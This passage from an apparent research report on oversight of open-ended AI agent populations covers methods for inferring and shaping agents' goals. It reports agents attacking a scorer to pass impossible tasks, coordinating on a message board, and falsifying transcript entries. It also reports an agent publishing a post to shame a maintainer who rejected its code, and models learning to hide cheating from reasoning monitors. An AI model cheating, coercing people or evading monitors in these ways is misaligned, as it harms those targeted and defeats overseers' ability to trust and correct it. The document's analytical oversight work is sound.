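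Whether passing by any means is an undesigned goal depends on how the agents acquired it. If training rewarded high scores however the agents obtained them, the agents learned what it rewarded, which is a specification problem. If training rewarded only honest success, they learned a goal that coincided with honest success during training, which would be goal misgeneralisation. METR's investigation did not cover training, so it does not show which happened.

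Researchers could at least test whether the attack had become an end in itself by giving the same agents impossible tasks and telling them that a correct report of impossibility counts as a pass. Agents that wanted to pass should write the report, while agents that valued breaking into systems for its own sake should keep attacking. METR could not have tried this with the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

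METR found that many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, although Fortune suggested in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating. One of these agents continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. The agents therefore had some ethical restraints, but these rarely stopped them. A few considered alerting a person, but METR found none that tried.

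### Help for other agents

Helping other agents is the best candidate in this incident for a goal beyond the assigned task. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR noticed none that tried to benefit from others' work without contributing. Some arranged for information about the scorer to reach the message board after their own runs had ended, when they could no longer use it. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing.

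Many of the volunteers believed they had little to lose, because their records showed that they had already seen the hidden text and the scorer would fail them anyway. One agent considering such an experiment wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." By contrast, the agent that first proposed sending back information about the scorer removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its task too great.

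Training may also explain the agents' helpfulness. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Their helpfulness may have been a designed behaviour that carried over to a setting where nobody wanted it. The agents may also have responded to other agents' requests as they would to a user's instructions, which would make their help a form of obedience.

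The message board allowed objectives to outlast the agents that first pursued them. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then organised several large projects and sent hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that could be traced to the newcomer. A goal written on a shared board can therefore spread through a population without any agent being copied or retrained.

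### How much of Moltbook was human

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Agents soon appeared to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out how much of this came from people. The OpenClaw software that runs many of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so irregular posting may mean that a person has stepped in. Li measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation,

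$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the average time between an agent's posts and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those times. If an agent posts every four hours on average with a standard deviation of one hour, its CoV is 0.25. Li treated values below 0.5 as signs of autonomy and values above 1 as signs of human influence.

Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% appeared autonomous, 54.8% appeared to be under human influence, and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six themes that attracted wide attention, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The phrase "my human", for example, came from the platform's own instructions to agents. Posts hostile to humanity fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of all posts after a security breach took the site offline for 44 hours and agents had to log in again.

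The percentages are uncertain because timing is an indirect measure. An unreliable computer could also make an agent post irregularly, and Li found no significant link between an agent's timing and either the content of its posts or its owner's profile. The main check on the method is therefore the shutdown, which should have affected the two groups differently. But Li reports in one place that the irregular agents returned first and in another that the regular ones did. The evidence that people started the most dramatic themes is suggestive, but the exact shares deserve little weight.

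An agent that posts at regular intervals may still be pursuing goals that a person gave it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write files that set their agents' beliefs, personalities and posting rules. An agent that no one had prompted that day could post a manifesto against humanity because its owner had told it to play a rebel.

### Drift away from stated personalities

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that most agents' posts matched their descriptions less closely after their most upvoted post. The study used a month of data on 148,335 agents and scored how similar in meaning each post was to its author's description of itself. Among the 9,214 agents with a usable description and enough posts, average similarity fell for 71% after the most upvoted post, and the overall average dropped from 0.345 to 0.256. If owners' descriptions fully determined what agents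 did, the posts should have stayed close to those descriptions.

Feng and colleagues conclude that social rewards pull agents away from their stated identities. This would matter if true, because an agent that came to seek upvotes would have a goal its owner might never have mentioned. But the comparison lacks a control group. The similarity of posts to agents' stated identities also declined with time alone, from 0.509 on an agent's first day to 0.476 by the seventh among agents active for at least a week. Comparing posts before and after a randomly chosen date would show how much of the drop was related to upvotes.

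Automated posts about a trading token also complicate the comparison. They made up 57.2% of all posts in the dataset (not counting comments), and more than half of them appeared on one day, 9 February. Unless the comparison excludes them, an agent that started making these posts after its most popular post would seem to have drifted, whether or not upvotes had influenced it.

The descriptions also had little influence to begin with. Feng and colleagues paired posts and comments with randomly chosen descriptions and set a threshold at the similarity that 5% of these pairs exceeded. Only 5.8% of real posts exceeded it, barely more than the 5% expected by chance. If a description barely affected an agent's posts, a move away from it is weak evidence that the agent's goals had changed. The measure also doesn't show what agents moved toward. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) interprets the result as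 a return to the broader behaviour that models learn from their training data, which would not require a new goal.

*Form Without Function* (2026) separates these influences by examining how agents' behavior changed when the platform's instructions did. Posting volume, commenting, upvoting and spam changed, but the agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary did not. The study attributes the behaviors that changed to the instructions and those that persisted to the underlying models. This leaves little for interaction between agents to explain, although habits agents picked up from one another might also survive a change of instructions.

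The agents also had little interaction from which goals could develop. Li found that only about 1% of the links between agents were reciprocal, meaning that each had commented on the other's posts, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. Feng and colleagues found that nearly two-thirds of posts received no comments. In the simulated societies described earlier, such as TerraLingua, agents shared food and territory, so they had more reason to respond to one another.

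### Agents that change their own instructions

An OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own SOUL.md file, which would be a more direct example of an agent changing its goals. The evidence is thin, because Sheth and colleagues relay the story from another report and it concerns a single agent. If the owner had told the agent to keep improving itself, the job was also a way of carrying out that request, even if some of the additions were unwelcome. To judge the case, we would need the owner's original instructions and a dated history of every change to the file.

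More public information exists about an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, but it leaves a similar gap. In February 2026, the agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls this an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

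Shambaugh interprets the post as an instrumental strategy for getting the change accepted. The agent may also have been imitating the many aggrieved programmers in its training data. A third possibility is that it was following its instructions, which included the line "Don't stand down". An agent following that line would probably fight a rejection.

Nobody seems to know who wrote the line "Don't stand down" in the agent's instructions. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator, who came forward anonymously, called the project a "social experiment" and had switched the agent between several AI models. The operator could not say which model had added or altered some of the instructions, and guessed that some changes came after the agent joined Moltbook. If a model wrote the line, it is a plausible undesigned goal, stored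 as text that anyone could read, but if the operator wrote it, the agent was doing roughly what it had been told.

### What incident records leave out

The Hugging Face investigation had far better records than either of these cases, but the records covered only part of what happened. METR studied about 1,300 transcripts and estimates that they contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified, though the falsifications METR found were only small, obvious tests. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the attackers ran on. Its analysis contained errors, often reflected the viewpoint of the agent it was describing, and may have misled the investigators without their noticing.

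OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate, and those dates exclude the period when the behaviour began. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company itself found that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. That would help show whether training had rewarded the agents' determination to pass or whether it was an accidental result.

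The records also lack a comparison group, because METR's main set of transcripts includes only agents that used the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, the board's users were about 6% of them. Some of the others must also have had impossible tasks, and their transcripts would show whether agents working alone gave up, reported the problem or cheated. If they cheated as readily as the board's users, the board gave agents new abilities without giving them a new goal.

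Such comparisons are harder to find for incidents outside a laboratory, because people tend to publicise the agent that attacks someone and not the many that accept a rejection quietly. Researchers can create them by deploying agents themselves. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) did this on Moltbook, using agents with different personalities, models and written rules. One set of rules gave the agent full autonomy and told it not to wait for human input. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they can compare what each agent did with what it had been told to do.

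## How overseers could detect an agent's goals

Overseers of an open-ended population often have to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, its internal workings or the history of the population that produced it, because they have no instructions to compare its behaviour with. Researchers who deploy their own agents know what they told each one to do, so they can look for departures from it.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

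Inverse reinforcement learning looks for rewards that would make a given policy the best choice, reversing the usual task of finding a policy that earns a given reward. Ng and Russell (2000) proposed the method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* as a way to learn skills from an expert and to find out what a natural system is optimising. They also characterised the set of all rewards that fit a given policy, which always contains more than one.

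Suppose the reward depends only on the agent's state. Let $P_{s,a}(s')$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and let $V^\pi(s')$ be the total future reward the agent can expect from $s'$ if it keeps to its policy $\pi$. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every state $s$ and every alternative action $a$,

$$\sum_{s'} P_{s,\pi(s)}(s')\,V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P_{s,a}(s')\,V^\pi(s').$$

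In other words, no other action leads to better prospects. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this condition in a set of lecture slides.

Many rewards can explain the same behavior. Suppose an agent in a corridor of four rooms always walks right to room 4 and stays there. A reward of 1 in room 4 and nothing elsewhere would explain this. So would rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the four rooms, or a penalty everywhere except room 4. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because every policy is then equally good. An overseer could rule out some of these by locking room 4. If the rewards rise from room to room, the agent should settle in room 3, whereas an agent rewarded only in room 4 has no reason to prefer room 3 to room 1.

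### Why more observation may not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that no such experiment removes. It arises when the observer doesn't know how good the agent is at getting what it wants. They call whatever turns a reward $R$ into a policy a planner, $p$, so that

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The observer sees only the agent's policy $\pi$ and must infer both its planner $p$ and its reward $R$. For any policy and any reward, some planner would produce that policy from that reward.

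The forager that heads for blue rocks may value them and plan well, or it may hate them and always choose the worst available action. It may also value nothing and follow a fixed rule, or find each step rewarding for its own sake. All four accounts predict the same behaviour in every world where the overseer might put it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account of an agent's behaviour won't reliably identify its goals. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program has to contain enough information to produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the policy alone. The account with a fixed rule adds almost nothing to that minimum, so it is among the simplest. A realistic account of someone's wishes and biases needs a longer program. Reversing both the planner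 and the reward also adds very little, so "hates rocks and plans backwards" is about as simple as "likes rocks and plans well". The argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about machines that try to learn what people want. Overseers of software are in a better position because they often know how the agent learned. Training that raises reward is very unlikely to produce a planner that reliably minimises it, so overseers can dismiss the explanation that the forager hates rocks. It is harder to rule out that an agent is just following a fixed rule. The assistants that opened with a compliment might have been following one, and so might many of the agents in the experiments described earlier. Observers who report an agent's goal should therefore state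 what they are assuming about its competence.

### Agents, devices and adaptation

The comparison that Langosco and colleagues used to distinguish a wrong goal from a failure builds on earlier work. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculated how well a mixture of possible goals predicts a system's actions, $M_g$, and how well a mixture of mechanical rules predicts them, $M_d$. If the two explanations start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent after it has followed the path $\tau$ is

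$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau) = \frac{M_g(\tau)}{M_g(\tau)+M_d(\tau)}.$$

One test compared two explanations for how a triangle moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. If the triangle was an agent, its goal was to reach one of the balloons, and it could make mistakes on the way. If it was a device, it followed a rule that chose each move from its last move and whatever was in front of it, which allowed about $10^{14}$ different rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the test favoured the device explanation by more than 100 million to 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the test favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. The test also favoured the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because even a clumsy path to such an awkward place is hard to explain by a simple rule.

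An overseer who assumes that goals are stable could mistake an agent whose goals are drifting for one that has none. This matters particularly in populations whose members keep changing. In one example, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. A model that assumed a single fixed goal explained this path worse than the mechanical rules did, so a test using that model would have classed the triangle as a device. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal, the agent model explained the path much better than the mechanical rules did.

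*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't trying to stop the water, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

In their simplest example, a mouse is between two squares, with cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. The experimenter then changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough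 trials to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will start going left, while one that goes right out of habit will keep trying to go right.

The experimenter can use the same approach to test whether the mouse wants something as a means or as an end. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If it wanted to be in a particular square only for the cheese, it should stop adjusting its choices when the ice changes. If it still adjusts them to reach that square, being there has become an end in itself.

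By this definition, a system may count as an agent only when considered together with the process that produced it. Kenton and colleagues note that a thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, a trained network with frozen weights generally doesn't count as an agent, but the network together with its training process does. In Tierra, for example, parasites adapted to resistant hosts as a population, not individually. Overseers who test one frozen member of a population could therefore find no adaptation, even though the process that produced it adapts constantly. A language-model agent, however, may adapt without retraining if someone tells it that the rules have changed.

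The definition comes with a procedure that, under certain assumptions, identifies decisions and goals from experiments. The results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the real goal is missing from the model, the procedure labels the causes of that goal as the goal. When Kenton and colleagues applied the procedure to a human and a robot that shared one objective, it assigned all their decisions to a single agent. It would have the same difficulty separating the agents in a population of copies trained on the same reward.

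### A measure of goal-directedness

Both methods classify a system as one thing or another, but a goal may influence behaviour only slightly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better someone can predict an agent's actions by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

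To do this, they need to know what pursuing a goal would look like at every level of skill. For each average score an agent could achieve on a goal $U$, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as not to assume anything else about the agent. Together these policies form the set $\Pi_U$. The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi$ towards $U$ is then

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathbf{Pa}_D) - \log\frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

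Here $D$ ranges over the agent's decisions, $\mathbf{Pa}_D$ is what the agent can observe before making decision $D$, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options it has at $D$.

Suppose a mouse can see whether cheese is to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal "get the cheese" gives that move a probability of 0.8. The prediction's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's actual move, which is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the highest possible value for one choice between two options.

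Doubling the value of cheese doesn't change the score, and an agent scores zero for any outcome it can't influence. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the goal predicts its behaviour just as well in reverse. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score can be given a minus sign when an agent does worse than chance. Longer tasks allow higher scores. With ten decisions among four options, the maximum is 10 × ln 4 (about 13.9), so a raw score means little without the size of the task.

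In a small grid world with a cliff, scores fell towards zero as the researchers made the agent's moves more random. Scores also fell when the researchers enlarged the target area, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the agent's score stayed high when they used the method to search for the goal that best predicted its moves. The agent always went to the nearest part of the target, so it looked strongly directed towards those few squares. The goal that best fits an agent's behaviour can therefore be narrower than the one it learned from.

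Like the scores in Habitats' cross-fitness matrix, MEG can't always distinguish a goal from things that accompany it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices affect a target only through some intermediate step, the agent scores at least as high for the step as for the target. Suppose a forager's actions affect how much it eats only through whether it holds a key to the food store. Its behaviour will look at least as directed towards holding the key as towards eating, even if it has no interest in the key itself. A high score therefore can't show that the forager values the key for its own sake. To test that, someone would still have to make the key useless and watch whether the forager keeps seeking it.

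Other limits affect language models especially. Any agent that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score relative to its own output, so measuring how strongly a model "aims at" the text it writes is uninformative. An overseer has to choose outcomes in the world to measure instead, and may not think of the right one. Calculating the score also requires running various policies in the agent's environment, which is easy in a grid world and much harder on the internet. Two nearly identical agents can also receive very different scores if one early difference takes them to different places.

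### Choosing tests that separate goals

Whichever measure an overseer uses, the choice of test matters more than the number of tests. Suppose a CoinRun agent has one of two goals, reaching the coin or reaching the end of the level, and the overseer considers them equally likely. Each observation multiplies the odds by a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{end}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{coin}\mid\text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{end})}{P(\text{coin})}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{end})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{coin})}.$$

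When the coin is at the end of every level, an agent whose goal is to get the coin behaves the same as one whose goal is to reach the end. The likelihood ratio between the two goals is therefore 1, so odds that started even are still even after a million levels.

Now the overseer moves the coin. Suppose an agent that wants to reach the end of the level passes the coin with probability 0.8, because it sometimes picks up the coin by accident. An agent that wants the coin passes it with probability 0.1, because it sometimes misses. Each pass multiplies the odds that the agent wants to reach the end by 8. After three passes, the odds are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 to 1. If the tests separated the goals less well, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the overseer would need about 28 passes in a row to be as confident.

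The calculation assumes that the three tests are independent. Running a predictable agent through the same level three times counts as only one test. The result also depends on the starting odds. An overseer who began at 99 to 1 in favour of the coin would finish at only about 5 to 1 in favour of the end.

The most important limit is that 512 to 1 compares only the two listed goals. Suppose the agent wants to reach the wall at the end, and an agent with that goal also passes the coin with probability 0.8. The tests then count strongly against the coin but don't favour either "go right" or "reach the wall" over the other. Langosco and colleagues needed their permeable wall to separate those two. More tests will not identify a goal that nobody has listed, although surprising behaviour may suggest one.

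Tests also fail if agents behave differently when they are being tested, as some organisms did in Avida. If an agent would collect the coin in any test it recognised, whichever of the two goals it had, then seeing it collect the coin in such a test wouldn't change the odds of either goal.

### Looking inside a network

Examining an agent's internals can help overseers distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. They identified parts of the network whose activity tracked the cheese's position. By changing that activity, they could partly control where the agent went, as if they had moved the cheese. They also found that the network pursued more than one goal, depending on the maze.

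The intervention makes this good evidence, because a network may contain information about cheese without using it. If changing the internal marker changes the agent's destination, the network is using the marker to choose where to go. The control was only partial because the network represented the cheese's position in several places, so an overseer who found and removed one marker could easily leave others in place.

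In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes onto marked squares. Simple classifiers trained on the agent's internal activity could tell which way it planned to move and push boxes before it did so, and changing the relevant activity changed its plan. This is strong evidence that the agent does more than follow a fixed set of reactions. It doesn't by itself identify the goal, because an agent could plan equally carefully to get boxes onto the marked squares or onto something that always looked like them in training.

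In both studies, the researchers had the great advantage of knowing what to look for. They could search for cheese or box movements because the games contained little else. A reward for being near pits, like the one Kanagawa and Doya's agents evolved, would be harder to find because nobody expected it.

### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a language model's hidden objective. They trained the model to seek high scores from reward models, which rate answers during training, by exploiting flaws in the ratings. Then they asked several teams to investigate the model without telling them what it had learned.

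Teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective by searching the data for suspicious material, looking for revealing features in the model's internal activity, and prompting the model in unusual ways. The team that could only exchange messages with the model failed to find it. This result is encouraging for developers who audit their own systems, but it suggests that outsiders with access only to a finished product could miss such an objective.

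An open-ended population would be harder to audit for at least two reasons. The researchers had planted a single objective, so the auditors had a definite answer to find, and they had planted it through documents that the auditors could search. A goal that grew out of thousands of rounds of selection or self-play might not be mentioned in any document. An audit that finds nothing is also hard to interpret unless the same auditors have recently found planted objectives in similar agents. Overseers could test the auditors by secretly adding a few agents with planted objectives to the population being audited.

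### Reading an agent's reasoning

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, which gives overseers evidence that foragers and maze solvers can't provide. METR relied largely on this reasoning to explain why agents joined the Hugging Face attack, since records of their actions alone would not have shown their motives.

An agent's written reasoning is useful to overseers only while it reflects what determines the agent's actions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI researchers reported that a language model caught more cheating by another model when it could read that model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they also penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the monitored model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it.

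Selection could have the same effect without any training against the monitor, as with the imaginary company's flattery filter. If an overseer deletes agents whose reasoning looks suspicious, those that cheat but write little about it survive and leave copies. Overseers can reduce this problem by never using the results of some monitors to decide which agents to copy. They would then have to act on those monitors' warnings in another way, such as pausing the whole run to investigate.

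### Family trees and evolutionary activity

An overseer who finds an agent with a worrying goal next needs to find out where the goal came from. A good lineage record contains each agent's parents, every change made to the agent, and the version of its environment. Ofria relied on lineages in Avida.

Lineages also make investigation much less work. Suppose an agent has 1,000 ancestors in a single line, and the overseer has a reliable test for the goal. The overseer can test the ancestor halfway back to learn which half to search next. About ten tests are enough to find a parent without the goal and a child with it, and the difference between those two is usually small enough to examine. If the goal appeared and disappeared several times, this search will still find one point where it appeared, though perhaps not the first.

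Sheth and colleagues warn that tracing the cause of behaviour in open-ended systems may be much harder than this. Small changes can set off long chains of effects, and investigators may be unable to recreate the environment as it was at the time. An overseer who knows which mutation came before a goal may not know whether that mutation would have produced the goal elsewhere. Saving complete copies of the population at regular intervals would help, because researchers could then rerun the history without that mutation.

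Family trees also don't show anything that spreads without agents being copied. At OpenAI, one agent's objectives reached others through a message board, so a record of parents and children would have shown nothing unusual. When agents communicate, overseers also need a record of what each agent read.

To find out whether selection is favouring a trait, artificial-life researchers use measures of evolutionary activity, which Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed in the 1990s. In a simple version, each trait has a counter that goes up by one for every generation in which the trait is present:

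$$A_i(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \delta_i(k),$$

where $\delta_i(k)$ is 1 if trait $i$ exists in generation $k$ and 0 otherwise. The researchers compare the result with a "shadow" population that has the same births, deaths and mutations but chooses its parents at random. Suppose the instruction "always seek thanks" lasts for 100 generations in a population of assistants, while similar instructions in the shadow population never last more than 30. Selection is then probably keeping it. Pilgrim and colleagues' random removal of agents served a similar purpose in the simulated market.

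Activity measures don't need a list of suspected goals, so they can flag something that nobody thought to test. However, they detect only that a trait persists, which doesn't show that it is a goal. A harmless habit that comes with a useful trait will score as highly as the trait itself, and so will slowness in foragers. An overseer can use the measures to decide which traits to examine, then use behavioural tests to find out whether those traits are goals.

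### Sampling a population too large to examine

In a large population, overseers can examine only some of the agents closely. If a fraction $f$ of them have a certain goal, and a test always detects it, the number an overseer must sample at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}.$$

This number is about 300 for a goal that 1% of agents share and about 3,000 for one that 0.1% share. It is almost the same whether the population has a hundred thousand members or a billion.

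Family trees can make sampling more efficient. Suppose a small family with its own inherited reward makes up 2% of a population. A random sample of 50 agents will miss it about 36% of the time. If the overseer divides the population into families and samples a few agents from each, the small family is certain to be included. This works less well if relatives have learned very different things during their lives.

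Sheth and colleagues suggest checking in layers, with monitors that are cheap to run screening every agent and passing doubtful cases to more capable, more expensive ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 agents pursue a harmful goal. If the first monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will pass on 90 harmful agents and 999 harmless ones. The second monitor then has to examine about 1,100 agents instead of 100,000. But it never sees the ten harmful agents that the first monitor missed, which may all have been missed for the same reason. Sending the second monitor a random sample of the unflagged agents as well would give the overseer some idea of how many harmful agents the first monitor misses.

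The overseer also has to repeat the checks often enough. A strongly favoured trait can spread through most of a population within 50 generations, so an overseer who checked only every 50 generations could miss its entire rise. Sheth and colleagues propose, as directions for research, that the tests change as the population does and that safety teams try to provoke failures in the whole process as well as in individual agents. They have not tested these proposals on an open-ended system.

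### Matching the method to the place

The best method depends on where the goal sits.

| Where the goal sits | How to examine it | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Readable reward code | Read it, then run it on invented situations to check for surprises | Anything the agent learned that differs from the reward |
| Evolved reward parameters | Give the reward function many situations and record what it pays for | How often the agent meets those situations, and what it learned from them |
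| Network weights | Run tests that separate likely goals, then change the network's internal activity and see whether behaviour changes | Goals that nobody listed, and duplicate representations |
| Text in a prompt or memory | Keep a dated history of every change, then remove a line and watch | Goals that come from the underlying model, and text that the agent ignores |

Text is the easiest evidence to search but can be the most misleading. Moltbook agents' descriptions of themselves had almost no measurable influence on their posts, so an overseer would have learned little from them about what the agents would do. An overseer can learn more by removing one line at a time. If an agent stops fighting rejections once "Don't stand down" is deleted, the line mattered, but if it continues, the behaviour probably has another source.

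### What new architectures would break

Ecoffet and colleagues point out that methods for looking inside neural networks often need a lot of manual analysis and are fitted to particular kinds of network. Open-ended search may eventually produce its own architectures and learning rules, as evolution produced neurons and brains. Even a moderately complex new design could take an enormous amount of work to understand, since neuroscientists have long been trying to reverse-engineer the human brain and have not finished.

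The maze solver shows how much current methods depend on a network's design. Its layers keep the layout of the maze, so a marker for cheese appears at a recognisable position. Overseers would need different tools for a network that scrambled that layout, even if it behaved identically. Reading agents' reasoning would fail even sooner if agents began to exchange information as numbers instead of sentences. A population that produced a new architecture every few hours could also outpace any team that took weeks to adapt its tools to each one.

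Ecoffet and colleagues hope that researchers will learn to interpret new architectures automatically, but they describe the problem as hard to define precisely enough for machine learning. In the meantime, they suggest trying existing methods on agents from today's open-ended systems to find out where the methods fail. Behavioural tests would be more likely to keep working if the architecture changed, since a tester can move a coin without knowing how an agent works. Family trees would also remain usable, as long as the system that copies the agents keeps the records and the agents can't edit them.

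## How overseers could shape the goals that emerge

Deleting agents with an unwelcome goal from an evolving population leaves the process that produced them running. To get different goals, overseers have to change that process. They can choose which agents leave copies, design the world the agents live in, limit what the process can try, or correct it while it runs. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested many of these ideas, but they say they offer "few confident recommendations" because so little research exists.

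### Breeding for obedience

The fox-breeding experiment is the most encouraging precedent. In a 40-year project, breeders selected foxes for tameness and had tame animals after 30 generations. They didn't need to understand a fox's brain to change how it behaved towards people. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that an open-ended process can produce creatures that respond well to shaping afterwards.

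Animal breeders predict such changes with the equation

$$R = h^2 S.$$

Here $S$ is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's average, $h^2$ is the share of that difference that offspring inherit, and $R$ is the change in the next generation's average. Suppose the imaginary company from earlier scores its assistants for obedience from 0 to 100. The average is 50, and the company copies only a group that averages 60. If the copies inherit half the difference, the next generation averages 55.

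The equation applies to the score, whatever the score measures. Suppose one of those five points comes from recognising the test better and the other four come from obedience. After eight generations at the same rate, the average is 90, but 8 of the 40 points gained come from a skill the company never wanted. Selection for one trait often changes others. In her 1999 account of the fox experiment, Lyudmila Trut reports "remarkable transformations" in animals bred for tameness.

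Boudry relies on this kind of selection when he argues that people will domesticate AI. He writes in Quillette that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Müller and colleagues reply that there is a trade-off between how useful an AI system is and how easy it is to control. They don't give an example, but an assistant that asks permission before every purchase would be easy to control and slow. Unlike the fox breeders, who could concentrate on tameness, a company also has to sell its product, so if customers preferred faster assistants, selection for usefulness would undo some of the selection for obedience.

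An agent that obeys everyone also obeys people who want to cause harm, so breeders would need to select for obedience to the right people, which is harder to test.

None of the experiments described so far bred AI agents for obedience. In the simulated market that fined errors, selection helped make language-model agents more accurate within 25 rounds, though repeated rewriting may explain about half of the improvement. Ofria's attempt to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster is closer to breeding for restraint. The organisms twice evolved ways around his test before he found a method that worked.

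### How many agents to remove

Overseers can also select against a trait by deleting agents that carry it. Suppose carriers copy themselves faster than other agents by a fraction $s$, and overseers remove a fraction $r$ of the carriers in each generation. The ratio of carriers to other agents then changes by a factor of $(1+s)(1-r)$ per generation. The trait declines only if this factor is below 1, which requires

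$$r > \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

If agents with a trait copy themselves 20% faster than agents without it, overseers must remove more than 0.2/1.2, or 16.7%, of the carriers in each generation to make the trait less common. Removing 30% multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 each generation, so the ratio halves about every four generations. The threshold is 50% for a trait that doubles the copying rate and 90% for one that multiplies it by ten.

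Overseers have to keep removing carriers for as long as carriers have their advantage. If they deleted 99% of the carriers once and then stopped, the trait would be as common as before after about 25 generations. Overseers also have to tell carriers from other agents, because deleting 30% of all agents at random would leave the carriers' advantage intact. If they wrongly delete 10% of the harmless agents, they need to remove more than 25% of the carriers to make the trait less common.

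Now suppose one carrier in 100 has a variant of the trait that the overseers' test catches only 10% of the time. The variant grows by a factor of 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 per generation while the ordinary form shrinks. The table shows the number of carriers for every 100,000 agents without the trait.

| Generation | Ordinary carriers | Hard-to-catch carriers | All carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
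| 10 | 173 | 22 | 195 |
| 20 | 30 | 47 | 77 |
| 40 | 1 | 217 | 218 |
| 60 | 0 | 1,013 | 1,013 |

For 20 generations, the overseers seem to be succeeding. By generation 60, there are as many carriers as at the start, but the overseers catch only about a third as many as they did then, because almost all carriers are now the kind the test misses. A fall in catches may therefore mean that the trait is disappearing or that the test is failing.

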